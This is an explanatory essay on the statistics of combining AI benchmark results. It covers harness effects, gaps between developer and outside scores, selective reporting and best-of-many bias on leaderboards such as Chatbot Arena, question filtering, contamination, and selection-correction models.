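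Nikola Jurkovic compared developers' own harnesses with ReAct and Triframe in METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). He recomputed each time horizon on many bootstrap samples (random redraws of the data) and counted how often the developer's harness gave the longer one. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples, or about half. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% of samples, which leans toward Triframe. Neither difference is significant at the 5% level, which would require a share below 2.5% or above 97.5%.

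Jurkovic checked for some obvious ways the comparison could be unfair. He read transcripts of tasks on which the developers' harnesses did much worse, and rescored answers that the scoring code had rejected for containing spaces or newlines. He also suspected that Claude Code needed more than the 8 million tokens (units of text) he had allowed, but raising the budget to 32 million barely changed the time horizon. The comparison still favored METR's harnesses in two ways. METR's adaptations of Claude Code and Codex were rough, and each developer's harness was probably compared with the stronger of METR's two, since preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct than with Triframe while GPT-5 does better with Triframe. With only two AI models, the test can't rule out moderate harness effects.

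ARC-AGI-3 is at the other extreme. An AI model plays unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra through two harnesses. The standard harness gives every AI model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter also keeps the AI model's private reasoning between moves and summarizes long histories instead of cutting them off. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the AI model thinks before it acts.

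| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Reasoning effort changed the score by up to 45 points in the standard harness and by about 3 points with the adapter, so the effect of one setting can depend heavily on another. The random-effects equation doesn't model this dependence, because it gives each setup a single separate shift. The scores also form two clusters, so a bell curve describes them poorly. An analyst who knows which harness each report used should include it in the equation as a known factor and use τ² for the remaining differences.

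Other AI models also score higher with an adapter than with the standard harness. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness at 81.2%, so whether it ranks above GPT-6.2 Astra depends on which set of scores a reader uses.

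METR compared complete agent harnesses, whereas ARC Prize's standard harness leaves out a kind of memory that OpenAI trains its AI models to use. That may explain why the choice of harness made little difference in METR's comparison but a large difference in the one involving ARC Prize's harness. It also suggests that τ differs between benchmarks and is larger where an AI model has to work through many steps.

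A change of harness in the middle of a trend can look like progress. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, has an official ARC-AGI-3 score of 7.8% on the standard harness, and GPT-6 Astra scored 55 points higher on the same harness. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 99.9% on a different harness. Comparing that with Sol's official score would give a gain of 92 points, 37 of which come from the change of harness.

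The date of a test can matter too, because developers sometimes change an AI model after release. In *GardenBench*, Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) ran about a hundred everyday tasks on leading AI models once a day for two weeks in August 2026, and the top three often swapped places. With so few tasks, ordinary variation between attempts could produce much of that movement, so it isn't good evidence that the AI models themselves changed from day to day. But they also report one case in July in which GPT-5.6 Sol may have become worse within days, around the time OpenAI announced changes to it.

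### When the developer and an outsider disagree

GPT-5.6 Sol's result is an unusually clear example of a developer's score differing from the official one, because both scores used the same AI model and games and the cause is known. On the public games, the model scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders traced the difference to two features of the official harness. It deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When they kept the reasoning and summarized the history, the score nearly tripled and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

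OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, and both figures come from its own post. However, ARC Prize later ran both kinds of harness on GPT-6 Astra and also found a very large gap, which supports OpenAI's explanation. ARC Prize replied at the time that official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The two positions are compatible, because OpenAI was describing what its AI model can do in its normal product settings and ARC Prize how AI models compare under identical conditions.

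Often nobody finds out why reports of the same model on the same benchmark disagree. Google reported that its Gemini model scored 71.8% on MMLU with five worked examples in the prompt, while outside researchers got 65.22%, according to Cummins-Mburu and colleagues. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so each score has a sampling error of only about 0.4 points, which is too small to explain the 6.6-point gap.

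Cases like these are a biased sample because people write about large gaps. Epoch AI's comparison of eight developers on GPQA Diamond, which was not chosen for its disagreements, found no gap above 2.8 points. An estimate of the usual difference between first-party and third-party scores should be closer to Epoch AI's result than to these cases, at least for question-and-answer tests.

### Why τ² has to be borrowed

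Ideally an analyst would estimate τ² separately for each AI model on each benchmark, as in the worked example, but the data rarely allow it. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) assembled about 102,000 published results for 5,816 AI models on 635 benchmarks. Of the 49,865 combinations of an AI model and a benchmark, 98.2% had scores from only one reporting party, and only 180 (0.4%) had scores from both the developer and an outsider.

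When different organizations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 groups (52%). Some of these differences could be due to chance, because the 5% threshold doesn't account for sampling error. Among all combinations with more than one reporting party, the share was only 7.2%, perhaps because many of those reports were not comparable.

These shares give a rough idea of τ. Suppose that each group has two reports, "5%" means five percentage points, and each score has a sampling error of 1.5 points. Then τ would be about 5 points if 52% of the gaps exceed 5 points, and about 1.3 points if 7.2% do. The higher estimate is probably closer to the truth if the lower share does include many reports that can't be compared, though groups with more than two reports would reduce that estimate somewhat.

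Analysts cannot replace τ² with known causes because reports leave out too much documentation. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of results lack at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test. Temperature is missing from 93.9% of results, and the limit on output length from 95.6%. For agentic benchmarks, no result came with the evaluation plan or the limits on the run. In the 180 combinations with both third-party and developer reports, third parties filled in 16.6% of the basic fields on average, and developers 0.0%.

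Results that only the developer reports are most common on agentic benchmarks, at 15.1%, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks. ARC-AGI-3 suggests that the harness also matters most on agentic benchmarks, so the lack of other reports does the most harm there.

The remedy is a hierarchical model, a statistical model that estimates many related quantities at once and lets the ones with little data borrow from the rest. For report i of AI model m on benchmark b, with scores in logits, it could be written:

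yₘᵦᵢ = θₘᵦ + δFₘᵦᵢ + uₘᵦᵢ + eₘᵦᵢ

uₘᵦᵢ ~ Normal(0, τᵦ²)

ln τᵦ ~ Normal(ln τ₀, ω²)

The symbol ~ means "is drawn from". F is 1 for a first-party report and 0 for a third-party one, so δ is the average advantage of first-party reports, and θ is the average true score across third-party setups. Each benchmark has its own heterogeneity τᵦ, and the last line assumes that these values cluster around a typical value τ₀. ω measures how much they differ between benchmarks. The estimate of τᵦ depends mostly on the benchmark's own data if it has many repeated reports, and is near τ₀ if it has none.

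Copied scores must be removed before estimating τ₀, because they match the originals exactly and would pull the estimate toward zero. Testers concentrate on well-known AI models and benchmarks, so the combinations with several reports are unlikely to be typical, and the heterogeneity among their reports may not carry over to other combinations.

### What a single report can support

When a model has only one report on a benchmark, the data contain no information about τ, so the width of the interval depends on the assumed value. Leaving τ out is also a strong assumption, since it means being certain that every setup would give the same true score. The table shows the 95% interval for the average over setups, given one report of 80% with a run-to-run error of 1.5 points.

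| Assumed τ in logits | Roughly, in points near 80% | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 76.9% to 82.8% |
| 0.15 | 2.4 | 73.9% to 85.0% |
| 0.3 | 4.8 | 68.4% to 88.1% |
| 0.6 | 9.6 | 54.9% to 92.9% |

A Bayesian analysis puts a prior on τ and averages over these rows. The prior is a probability distribution that describes which values of τ are plausible before seeing the data. For question-and-answer benchmarks, a reasonable choice is the positive half of a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.3 logits. It puts half of the probability below 0.2 logits and about 5% above 0.59. The rough estimates from the *Evaluation Cards* data, 1.3 and 5 points, correspond to about 0.08 and 0.33 logits for scores near 80%, and both are plausible under this prior.

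The same prior would be a poor choice for agentic benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra's two best scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, are more than 6 logits apart, which is practically impossible under that prior. Logits exaggerate differences so close to 100%, and the ARC-AGI-3 score is not a simple share of correct answers, but even a much smaller gap would be extremely unlikely under the prior. Agentic benchmarks need their own τ₀, with a prior that allows for occasional very large effects. An analyst should also report how the results change under a few different priors, since the choice of prior can't be tested against the data and may determine most of the interval's width.

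### What the first-party term measures

A positive δ can have two causes. Developers know how their AI models work best, so their setups may bring out abilities that an outsider's setup misses. This is better elicitation, and the higher score reflects real ability. Developers can also bias the score upward by tuning prompts on the test questions, using a lenient scoring rule or leaving out their weaker results.

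Whether the gap comes from bias or elicitation changes the estimate. Suppose a developer reports 80% and δ is 0.3 logits, about the size of the Gemini gap on MMLU. Subtracting δ gives 74.8%. If the whole gap is bias, 74.8% is the better estimate of what the AI model can do. If the whole gap is elicitation, the AI model can score 80%, and 74.8% is what a typical outsider would get. Pairs of first-party and third-party scores show only the sum of the two effects, however many pairs there are, so the prior alone would determine how the gap is split between them.

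Separating them takes a different kind of data, in which an outsider runs the developer's recommended setup. The equation can then have two terms in place of one:

yₘᵦᵢ = θₘᵦ + ηAₘᵦᵢ + βFₘᵦᵢ + uₘᵦᵢ + eₘᵦᵢ

A is 1 if the run used the developer's recommended settings, no matter who ran it. Comparing third-party runs with and without those settings lets us estimate η, the elicitation effect. The remaining first-party advantage, β, is then mostly bias, though it can also include expertise that the published settings don't capture.

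ARC Prize's runs of GPT-6 Astra provide this kind of data. They show a very large η on that benchmark, but they don't help estimate β. The 99.9% on OpenAI's launch page matches ARC Prize's result to the decimal and is probably the same measurement, so it can't serve as an independent first-party score.

### Which setup the pooled number should describe

The pooled score could describe a typical setup, the best setup or a standard one, and the choice can matter more than the statistical method.

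The random-effects average estimates the score in a typical setup, but which setup is typical depends on the ones testers happened to use. If three more leaderboards adopted ARC Prize's standard harness, GPT-6.2 Astra's average would fall even though the model hadn't changed. When the setups fall into two clusters, the average may not match either one. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with one harness and 100% with another, and the midpoint is about 85%, which it scored with neither.

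Using the score from the best setup is the natural choice for someone who wants to know what an AI model can do, such as a safety evaluator worried about dangerous abilities. Epoch AI does this for the ECI. But the highest score tends to rise with the number of reports. With the spread in the worked example, an AI model with four reports would on average appear 6.4 points better than an equally capable one with a single report. Famous AI models attract more testers, so taking the maximum favors them. Part of that advantage is real, because more testing finds better setups, but part of it is luck.

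A standard setup makes comparisons fair in one sense, since every AI model faces the same conditions. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score with separate labels. It says that its standard harness shows how AI models compare through the same minimal interface, while the adapter shows how well an AI model performs with the tools its developer designed for it. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in a third harness that let the model write and run code, and described those results as the combined performance of the AI model and its tools.

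A standard harness can make a trend over several years look flatter than it is. Developers train newer AI models to rely on features such as retained reasoning, and a harness that predates those features lowers the scores of newer models more than those of older ones. Using the best available setup avoids this, but part of the measured progress then comes from better harnesses, which a forecaster has to be willing to count as AI progress.

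The most useful target for a capability trend is probably the score that a third party gets with the developer's recommended settings. Those settings test each AI model's ability fairly, and the third party keeps the developer from running or scoring the test. This score is θ + η in the last equation. Few combinations of AI model and benchmark have a direct measurement of it, so the hierarchical model would have to infer most of these scores from a single report, with an interval that is often 10 points or more on either side.

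## Selective reporting and what can be done about it

Published scores are often not a fair sample of all the scores that testers obtained, although the hierarchical model in the previous section treats them as one. Developers choose which results to show, outsiders choose which AI models to test, and benchmark designers choose which questions to keep. When these choices depend on the scores, the published average differs from the true one. Adding more reports doesn't fix this if their results were selected in the same way.

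### Which benchmarks a developer shows

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) recorded the benchmarks that eleven AI developers highlighted in their launch announcements during 2025. It found 231 benchmarks across 139 releases. Of these benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in the announcements of only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) in only one release. Even the most popular benchmark, the 2025 edition of the AIME mathematics competition, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

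Selective reporting doesn't explain all of this variety. The dataset includes image, audio and video models, which need different tests from chatbots, and it leaves out model cards, where developers may report more results. The numbers therefore show how much freedom developers have in choosing benchmarks, but not how often they use it to hide a bad result.

Developers also write some of the benchmarks. In 36 cases, a developer highlighted its own AI model's score on a benchmark that it had wholly or partly created, and more than half of those benchmarks dated from 2025. OpenAI alone highlighted scores on ten of its own benchmarks.

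When a score is missing, outsiders usually can't tell why. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of two Indian models, Param2 and Krutrim-2, that have no published score on GPQA Diamond. Their developers may never have run the test, or may have run it and kept the result private.

### Which variant gets the score

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by users' votes. A user enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into scores, on a scale where a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning.

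Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some developers privately tested many unreleased variants on the Arena and then published a score for only one. They counted 27 private variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. Meta tested another 16 on the Arena's separate leaderboard for images.

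Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of an AI model called Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two variants of a larger Aya model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard.

LMArena, which runs the Arena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any developer may test as many variants as capacity allows, under a policy published in March 2024, and that the intervals around the two identical copies' scores overlap. The intervals do overlap. Each score has a standard error of about 11 points, so chance alone would often produce a gap of 17 points. But a developer who chooses the best of many variants benefits from this same random variation.

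LMArena had earlier stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found this reply disappointing because it did not address developers' ability to try dozens of variants, release one and quietly drop the rest.

Llama 4 also showed a gap in the policy. Meta's launch text, which Willison quotes, advertised a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. The score ranked second on the leaderboard, but the public couldn't download that version, as Malik (2025) pointed out in *Meta Fudging Facts Again. This time about AI*. LMArena said that Meta should have made clear that it had customized the model to please human voters. It added the public version to the Arena and changed its rules, according to a statement that Willison reproduces. In the votes that LMArena released, the experimental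 version gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

The public Llama 4 Maverick ranked 15th of 101 AI models on the ECI at its release, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*. The two rankings measure different things, so the drop from 2nd to 15th is only suggestive. Stronger evidence comes from Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, who said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

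### How large the bias is

Suppose a developer tests k equally good variants, whose scores differ only through noise with standard deviation σ. Let Φ(x) be the chance that one score falls less than x standard deviations above the true mean. The chance that all k do is Φ(x)ᵏ. Differentiating this gives the probability density of the highest score, and averaging over that density gives its expected excess over the mean, in units of σ:

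eₖ = ∫ x · k · φ(x) · Φ(x)ᵏ⁻¹ dx

Here φ is the density of the bell curve. The excess is 0.56 standard errors for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for fifty, so the first few extra variants account for most of it. On GPQA Diamond, where a score of 80% has a standard error of 2.8 points, the best score among ten equally capable variants would on average be more than 4 points too high.

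That figure assumes that the variants' errors are independent, but the variants answer the same questions and tend to miss the same ones. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the shared part of the error doesn't affect which variant scores highest, and the excess falls to eₖσ√(1−ρ).

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured the correlation ρ for five fine-tuned versions of a small AI model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on MMLU and GSM-8K. Pooling all the questions gave a correlation of 0.90, but the right figure for the combined score was 0.46. GSM-8K contributes 91% of the noise in that score because the two benchmarks are weighted equally and GSM-8K has far fewer questions. A correlation of 0.46 would lower the GPQA bias to 3.2 points, while 0.90 would lower it to 1.4. Resampling whole MMLU subjects instead of single questions raised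 the correlation to 0.92.

Real differences between variants also reduce the bias. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of ω, the winner's expected excess is eₖ√(ω² + σ²). A share σ²/(ω² + σ²) of that excess is luck, and the rest is the winner's higher true score.

This explains most of the dispute over the Arena. Singh and colleagues put the simulated gain at about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. In the technical note *Feedback on Figure 7*, the Arena's operators object that the simulation mixes real differences between variants with noise. Their own simulation, which uses identical variants, gives a gain of about 11 points with 50 variants and 3,000 votes each.

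A rough check supports the smaller number. A win rate of 50% over 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 0.037 logits, or 6 Arena points, and 2.25 times that is 14 points. A gain of 14 points is still enough to move a model up a few places on a leaderboard where four AI models were within 17 points of each other. This estimate covers only the gain from luck, not the case where a developer publishes one variant's score and releases another.

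Nobody outside a company knows how many variants it tried. Yang and Chen therefore calculate, for each assumed value of ρ, how many hidden variants a developer could have tried before a published lead stops being statistically significant. They applied this to 394 gaps between neighboring ranks on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Only three were significant before any correction for selection, and one of those is no longer significant if the developer tried three or more variants.

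A developer can also select scores by a threshold, for example by publishing a score only if it is above the AI model's true mean. If scores are normally distributed around that mean, the published scores are on average φ(0)/(1 − Φ(0)) = 0.399/0.5 ≈ 0.80 standard deviations too high.

### The best result across settings

The ECI uses each AI model's best score, which also creates a best-of-many bias. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the best score is chosen from runs with different settings, such as reasoning effort and the company hosting the model. Epoch AI combines results only for versions with the same name and release date, so later updates don't add more scores to choose from.

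If six settings were equally good and each score had run-to-run noise of 1.5 points, the highest score would be 1.9 points too high on average. More reasoning effort usually helps, so often only one or two settings have a realistic chance of the top score. With two equal settings, the bias is 0.8 points. This bias is always upward, so it doesn't cancel out when the ECI combines many benchmarks. The combined scores can also come from different settings, such as high effort on one test and medium effort on another, giving a result that no single setting achieves.

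Taking the maximum score across effort settings probably makes the ECI trend slightly too steep, because newer AI models often have several settings and those of 2023 had none. A bias that affected all models equally would not change the trend. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an alternative index, treats every effort setting as a separate test-taker, which removes the bias from taking a maximum but spreads the scores over more test-takers.

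### Which AI models outsiders test

Outside evaluators also choose what to test. Epoch AI prioritizes frontier models, so it has fewer scores for smaller ones, according to its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

Singh and colleagues found that AI models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of the Arena's battles in a day, while the startup Reka's never exceeded 3.3%. The Arena had also cut 205 of its 243 public AI models to almost no battles without notice, but officially listed only 47 as retired. About 64% of these 205 were open-weight or open-source. LMArena says it shows the best AI models more often to give users a better experience.

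Outsiders rarely skip a leading AI model, so their choice of which models to test does little to distort trends in frontier capability. It matters more for estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones. Frontier trends have a separate selection problem, because a lucky score can set a record.

### Which questions survive

Benchmark designers often keep only the questions that current AI models get wrong. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) criticizes Humanity's Last Exam for this, saying that its organizers kept only questions that all five of their chosen models failed.

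Suppose two AI models, A and B, can each solve a random half of a large pool of questions. If a benchmark designer keeps only the questions that A fails, A scores 0% and B scores 50%, though they are equally good. A trend that uses this benchmark understates the ability of the models used to filter the questions and exaggerates the improvement in the first models released after them. The effect is smaller if A's failures were partly due to chance, since A would then solve some of the remaining questions on a second attempt.

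Keeping only the questions that an AI model fails also raises the share of faulty questions in the test. Suppose that 5% of the candidate questions have wrong answer keys, and that the model solves 70% of the sound ones. It fails nearly all of the faulty questions and 30% of the sound ones, so the share of faulty questions in the final test rises to about 15%. If the model solves 90% of the sound ones, the share rises to 34%.

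This may help to explain a July 2025 finding by the research organization FutureHouse, which Baack and colleagues cite, that 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. Developers kept using the test, and more than 60% of its mentions in the 2025 launch announcements came after that review.

### Questions that leak into training data

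An AI model trained on a benchmark's questions can score well by memorizing the answers. If it has memorized a fraction c of the questions and would solve a fraction p of the others, its expected score is c + (1−c)p. Memorizing 10% of the questions raises a true score of 70% to 73%, which is only 0.15 logits, but raises a true score of 10% to 19%, which is 0.75 logits. A small leak therefore distorts capability estimates most on hard benchmarks, which are also the ones that distinguish the leading AI models.

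Independent reruns can't detect scores inflated by memorization, because every tester who runs the same questions gets the same inflated score. Errors in the answer key sometimes can, since an AI model that knows the subject should disagree with a wrong answer, while one that memorized the test will repeat it. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* examined reward models, which grade other models' answers, and found that one agreed with detected errors 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Memorization would produce that pattern, but so would heavy tuning toward the benchmark.

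Who controls the questions matters too. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports that OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, and that neither OpenAI nor Epoch AI disclosed this until OpenAI released its o3 results. OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Outsiders had no way to check whether it kept that promise, though this doesn't show that it broke it. Epoch AI also reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimize for benchmarks more aggressively than developers of closed models, which would make open-weight models look closer to closed ones than they are.

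### Why the standard corrections don't fit

Medical researchers have studied selective publication for decades. Their simplest tool is the funnel plot, which shows each study's result against its standard error. Small studies scatter widely and large ones cluster near the true effect, so a full set of studies forms a symmetrical funnel. If researchers leave disappointing small studies unpublished, one side of the funnel is missing.

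Egger's test measures the asymmetry by fitting a line through the studies, weighted by precision:

yᵢ = b₀ + b₁sᵢ

Here yᵢ is study i's result and sᵢ is its standard error. A slope b₁ far from zero suggests selection, because the bias from a threshold is proportional to the standard error. The precision-effect test (PET) uses b₀, the predicted result of a study with no sampling error, as the corrected estimate. A variant, PEESE, replaces sᵢ with sᵢ², since selection affects precise studies less. Analysts usually switch to PEESE when the PET estimate differs significantly from zero.

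All of these methods need studies of different sizes. Reports on GPQA Diamond all use the same 198 questions, so their standard errors differ only because the scores differ. Above 50%, a higher score automatically has a smaller standard error.

For example, the fitted line slopes steeply downward for the four invented scores from the previous section (72%, 78%, 81% and 87%) when their standard errors come from the usual formula for 198 questions. PET gives a "corrected" score of about 130% and PEESE gives 106%, but neither result has anything to do with selective reporting.

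Benchmarks vary in size, but size is confounded with other properties. The hardest tests are often small because experts take a long time to write each question, so a developer's results on small and large tests could differ because of difficulty alone.

The Vevea–Hedges method models selection directly by dividing p-values into ranges, for example below and above 0.025, and estimating the relative chance of publication in each. This suits a field in which journals prefer significant results, but AI developers mostly care about rank. A one-point lead on GPQA Diamond is far from significant, yet it still puts an AI model at the top of a launch table. Benchmark scores also have no natural "zero effect" to test against.

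Copas models add a second equation for whether a study gets published:

zᵢ = a₀ + a₁/sᵢ + dᵢ

Researchers publish study i when zᵢ is above zero. The error dᵢ can correlate with the error in the study's result, and the strength of that correlation determines the bias. This model is closer to the AI case because selection can depend on things that outsiders don't see. But if all the standard errors are equal, a₁/sᵢ is the same for every report and doesn't help identify which ones are missing. The estimate then depends entirely on the assumption that the errors are normally distributed.

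### A selection model based on rank

A better correction starts with how developers choose. Let f(y) be the distribution of scores that a developer could have obtained, with mean θ and standard deviation s, which covers sampling error and differences between setups. Let w(y) be the chance of publishing a score of y. The distribution of published scores is then

p(y | published) = w(y)f(y) / ∫ w(y)f(y) dy

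The integral is the overall chance of publication, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. An analyst estimates θ by maximizing this likelihood instead of f(y) alone.

For selection by rank, a simple w uses the best score r that a rival had published at the time. It equals 1 if y is at least r, and a smaller number a if y is below r. Only the ratio matters, because any constant in w cancels. With c = (r − θ)/s, the average bias of a published score is

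s(1−a)φ(c) / (a + (1−a)(1−Φ(c)))

The table gives this bias in units of s.

| Rival's score compared with the AI model's true score | Losing scores never published (a = 0) | Published a quarter as often (a = 0.25) | Published half as often (a = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation below | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Equal | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| 1 standard deviation above | 1.53 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
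| 2 standard deviations above | 2.37 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

If a developer never publishes a loss, the bias is worst for its weaker AI models, because they need the most luck to win. But publishing even a quarter of its losses leaves little bias in the published scores of a model that is far behind, because most of those scores are then losses.

An analyst can't estimate *a* from published scores alone, because a high score could come from a strong AI model or from a weaker one whose developer hides its losses. The analyst also needs to know something about the unpublished scores. The Arena's operators have the scores of the private variants and could estimate *w* directly.

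An analyst could also estimate a from third-party tests. Suppose outsiders run an AI model on 40 benchmarks, and it beats its best rival on 20 and loses on 20. If the developer published 12 of the wins and 3 of the losses, a is about (3/20)/(12/20), or 0.25. The 95% interval is wide, from about 0.08 to 0.75, so the analyst would have to combine results from many of the developer's AI models. Few AI models have enough third-party scores for this. Noise in the outsiders' scores would also cause some wins to be counted as losses and some losses as wins, which would pull the estimate of a toward 1.

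Another source of information is an instrument, a variable that affects whether a score gets published but not the score itself. *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (Howe, 2026) tested how much an instrument matters, using a Heckman model, which resembles a Copas model. In simulations with strong hidden selection, ordinary intervals meant to contain the truth 90% of the time did so 64% of the time in the regions with the most missing data. The standard two-step Heckman correction raised this to 89% with an instrument but lowered it to 40% without one.

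Howe then fitted the statistical model to published benchmark results from the website Papers with Code, without an instrument. In 8 of 13 fits, the estimated correlation between publication and score reached its limit of plus or minus 1, a sign that the data couldn't determine it. The other estimates differed even in the direction of selection. Howe suggests using benchmark release dates as an instrument. A developer can't have withheld a score at launch on a test that didn't yet exist, so results that outsiders later add for such tests don't depend on the developer's choice of what to report.

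### What an empty cell means

Capability scales have a similar problem because they must handle missing scores. The ECI summarizes an AI model's results on the benchmarks it has taken and ignores the rest. This is correct only if, given the known scores, the chance that a score is missing doesn't depend on what it would have been.

Statisticians distinguish three situations, which *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) simulates for AI evaluations. Data are missing completely at random if, for example, a server timed out. They are missing at random if the gaps depend only on things the analyst knows, such as which questions or AI models are involved. They are missing not at random if the gaps depend on the missing values themselves, which the paper simulates by deleting all the wrong answers to some questions. Only the last case breaks the assumption,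 and a developer that hides poor scores creates it.

Suppose an AI model's results scatter around the level that its overall capability predicts, with a standard deviation of 0.4 logits. Its developer runs ten benchmarks and publishes the five with results above that level. Those five are on average 0.32 logits too high, so a model that should score 70% appears to score 76%. The published results are also unusually close together, which shrinks their standard error to about 0.11 logits, so the estimate is about three standard errors too high.

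In a joint fit, withheld low scores make a benchmark look easier than it is, which also lowers the estimated capability of AI models whose developers published everything. If all developers withheld scores to the same degree, the errors would largely cancel, and the estimated gaps between AI models would be about right.

Selective reporting distorts the trend if its effect on scores changes over time. The early years rely more on developers' reports than the recent ones do. If developers were equally selective throughout, the early AI models look too capable, and the measured trend is too flat. Taking the best result across settings biases the trend in the opposite direction, and nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger.

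### What works in practice

The most effective remedy is for outsiders to run the tests and publish every result. Epoch AI runs 13 of the ECI's benchmarks itself and takes 32 from external leaderboards, so developers can't choose which of those scores to show. Independent testing doesn't remove contamination or cover AI models that nobody chooses to test.

Developers could also declare their benchmarks and settings in advance, as medical researchers do when they register a trial. Readers would then notice if a score was missing. Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every private variant's score, prohibit retractions, and limit the number of private variants, for example to three per developer. Wohnig and colleagues propose secret tests whose organizers publish a digital fingerprint of the questions and answers beforehand, so that nobody can change the test unnoticed after seeing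 the results. The organizers would also replace some of the questions in each round.

A developer can remove the best-of-many bias without a statistical model by picking a variant with one set of questions or votes and scoring it with a new set. In its response, LMArena promised a "provisional" label for AI models from developers that tested more than ten variants in parallel, until each model has 2,000 new votes. The label helps, but the old votes still bias the score if they stay in the average. In LMArena's example of an 11-point bias after 3,000 votes, adding 2,000 new votes would leave a bias of 11 × 3,000/5,000, or 6.6 points. A score based only on the new votes would not have this bias, but its error bar would be wider.

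When the missing scores can't be obtained, an analyst can give bounds. Suppose a developer publishes 10 scores from a standard set of 15 benchmarks, with an average of 80%. If the average of the missing five could be anywhere from 0% to 80%, the true average is between 53% and 80%. If the developer's previous AI model averaged 65% on those five, and the new one does at least as well, the range narrows to 75–80%. These bounds assume that the hidden scores are no better on average than the published ones, but they can be calculated without estimating w.

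A last check is to refit the capability scale without first-party scores and see how much the trend changes. This removes little evidence about recent AI models, but the ECI would lose its 14 developer-reported benchmarks, which provide much of the evidence about the AI models of 2023, so the check is weakest for that period. An analyst can partly make up for this by rerunning the old benchmarks on early AI models that are still available, especially open-weight ones, since their developers can't shut them down.

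## Putting different benchmarks on one scale

Even complete and honestly reported scores don't measure capability directly, because scoring 70% on one benchmark can require a much more capable AI model than scoring 70% on another. To compare scores across benchmarks, researchers assume that each AI model has a latent capability, an unobserved number that determines its expected score on every benchmark. They then estimate the capabilities and benchmark properties that best explain all the scores at once.

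The approach comes from item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing. In its common two-parameter form, IRT gives each student an ability θ and each question a difficulty b and a slope a. The chance of a correct answer is σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the S-shaped logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1.

Ho and colleagues apply the same curve to a whole benchmark instead of a single question:

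expected score = σ(αᵦ(Cₘ − Dᵦ))

Cₘ is the capability of AI model m, Dᵦ is the difficulty of benchmark b, and αᵦ is the benchmark's slope. An AI model whose capability equals the difficulty has an expected score of 50%. The logit of the expected score is αᵦ(Cₘ − Dᵦ), so each extra unit of capability raises it by αᵦ. The curve runs from 0% to 100%, so the analyst needs to rescale scores from a test where guessing earns 25% before fitting the curve to them.

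### Two benchmarks with one difficulty

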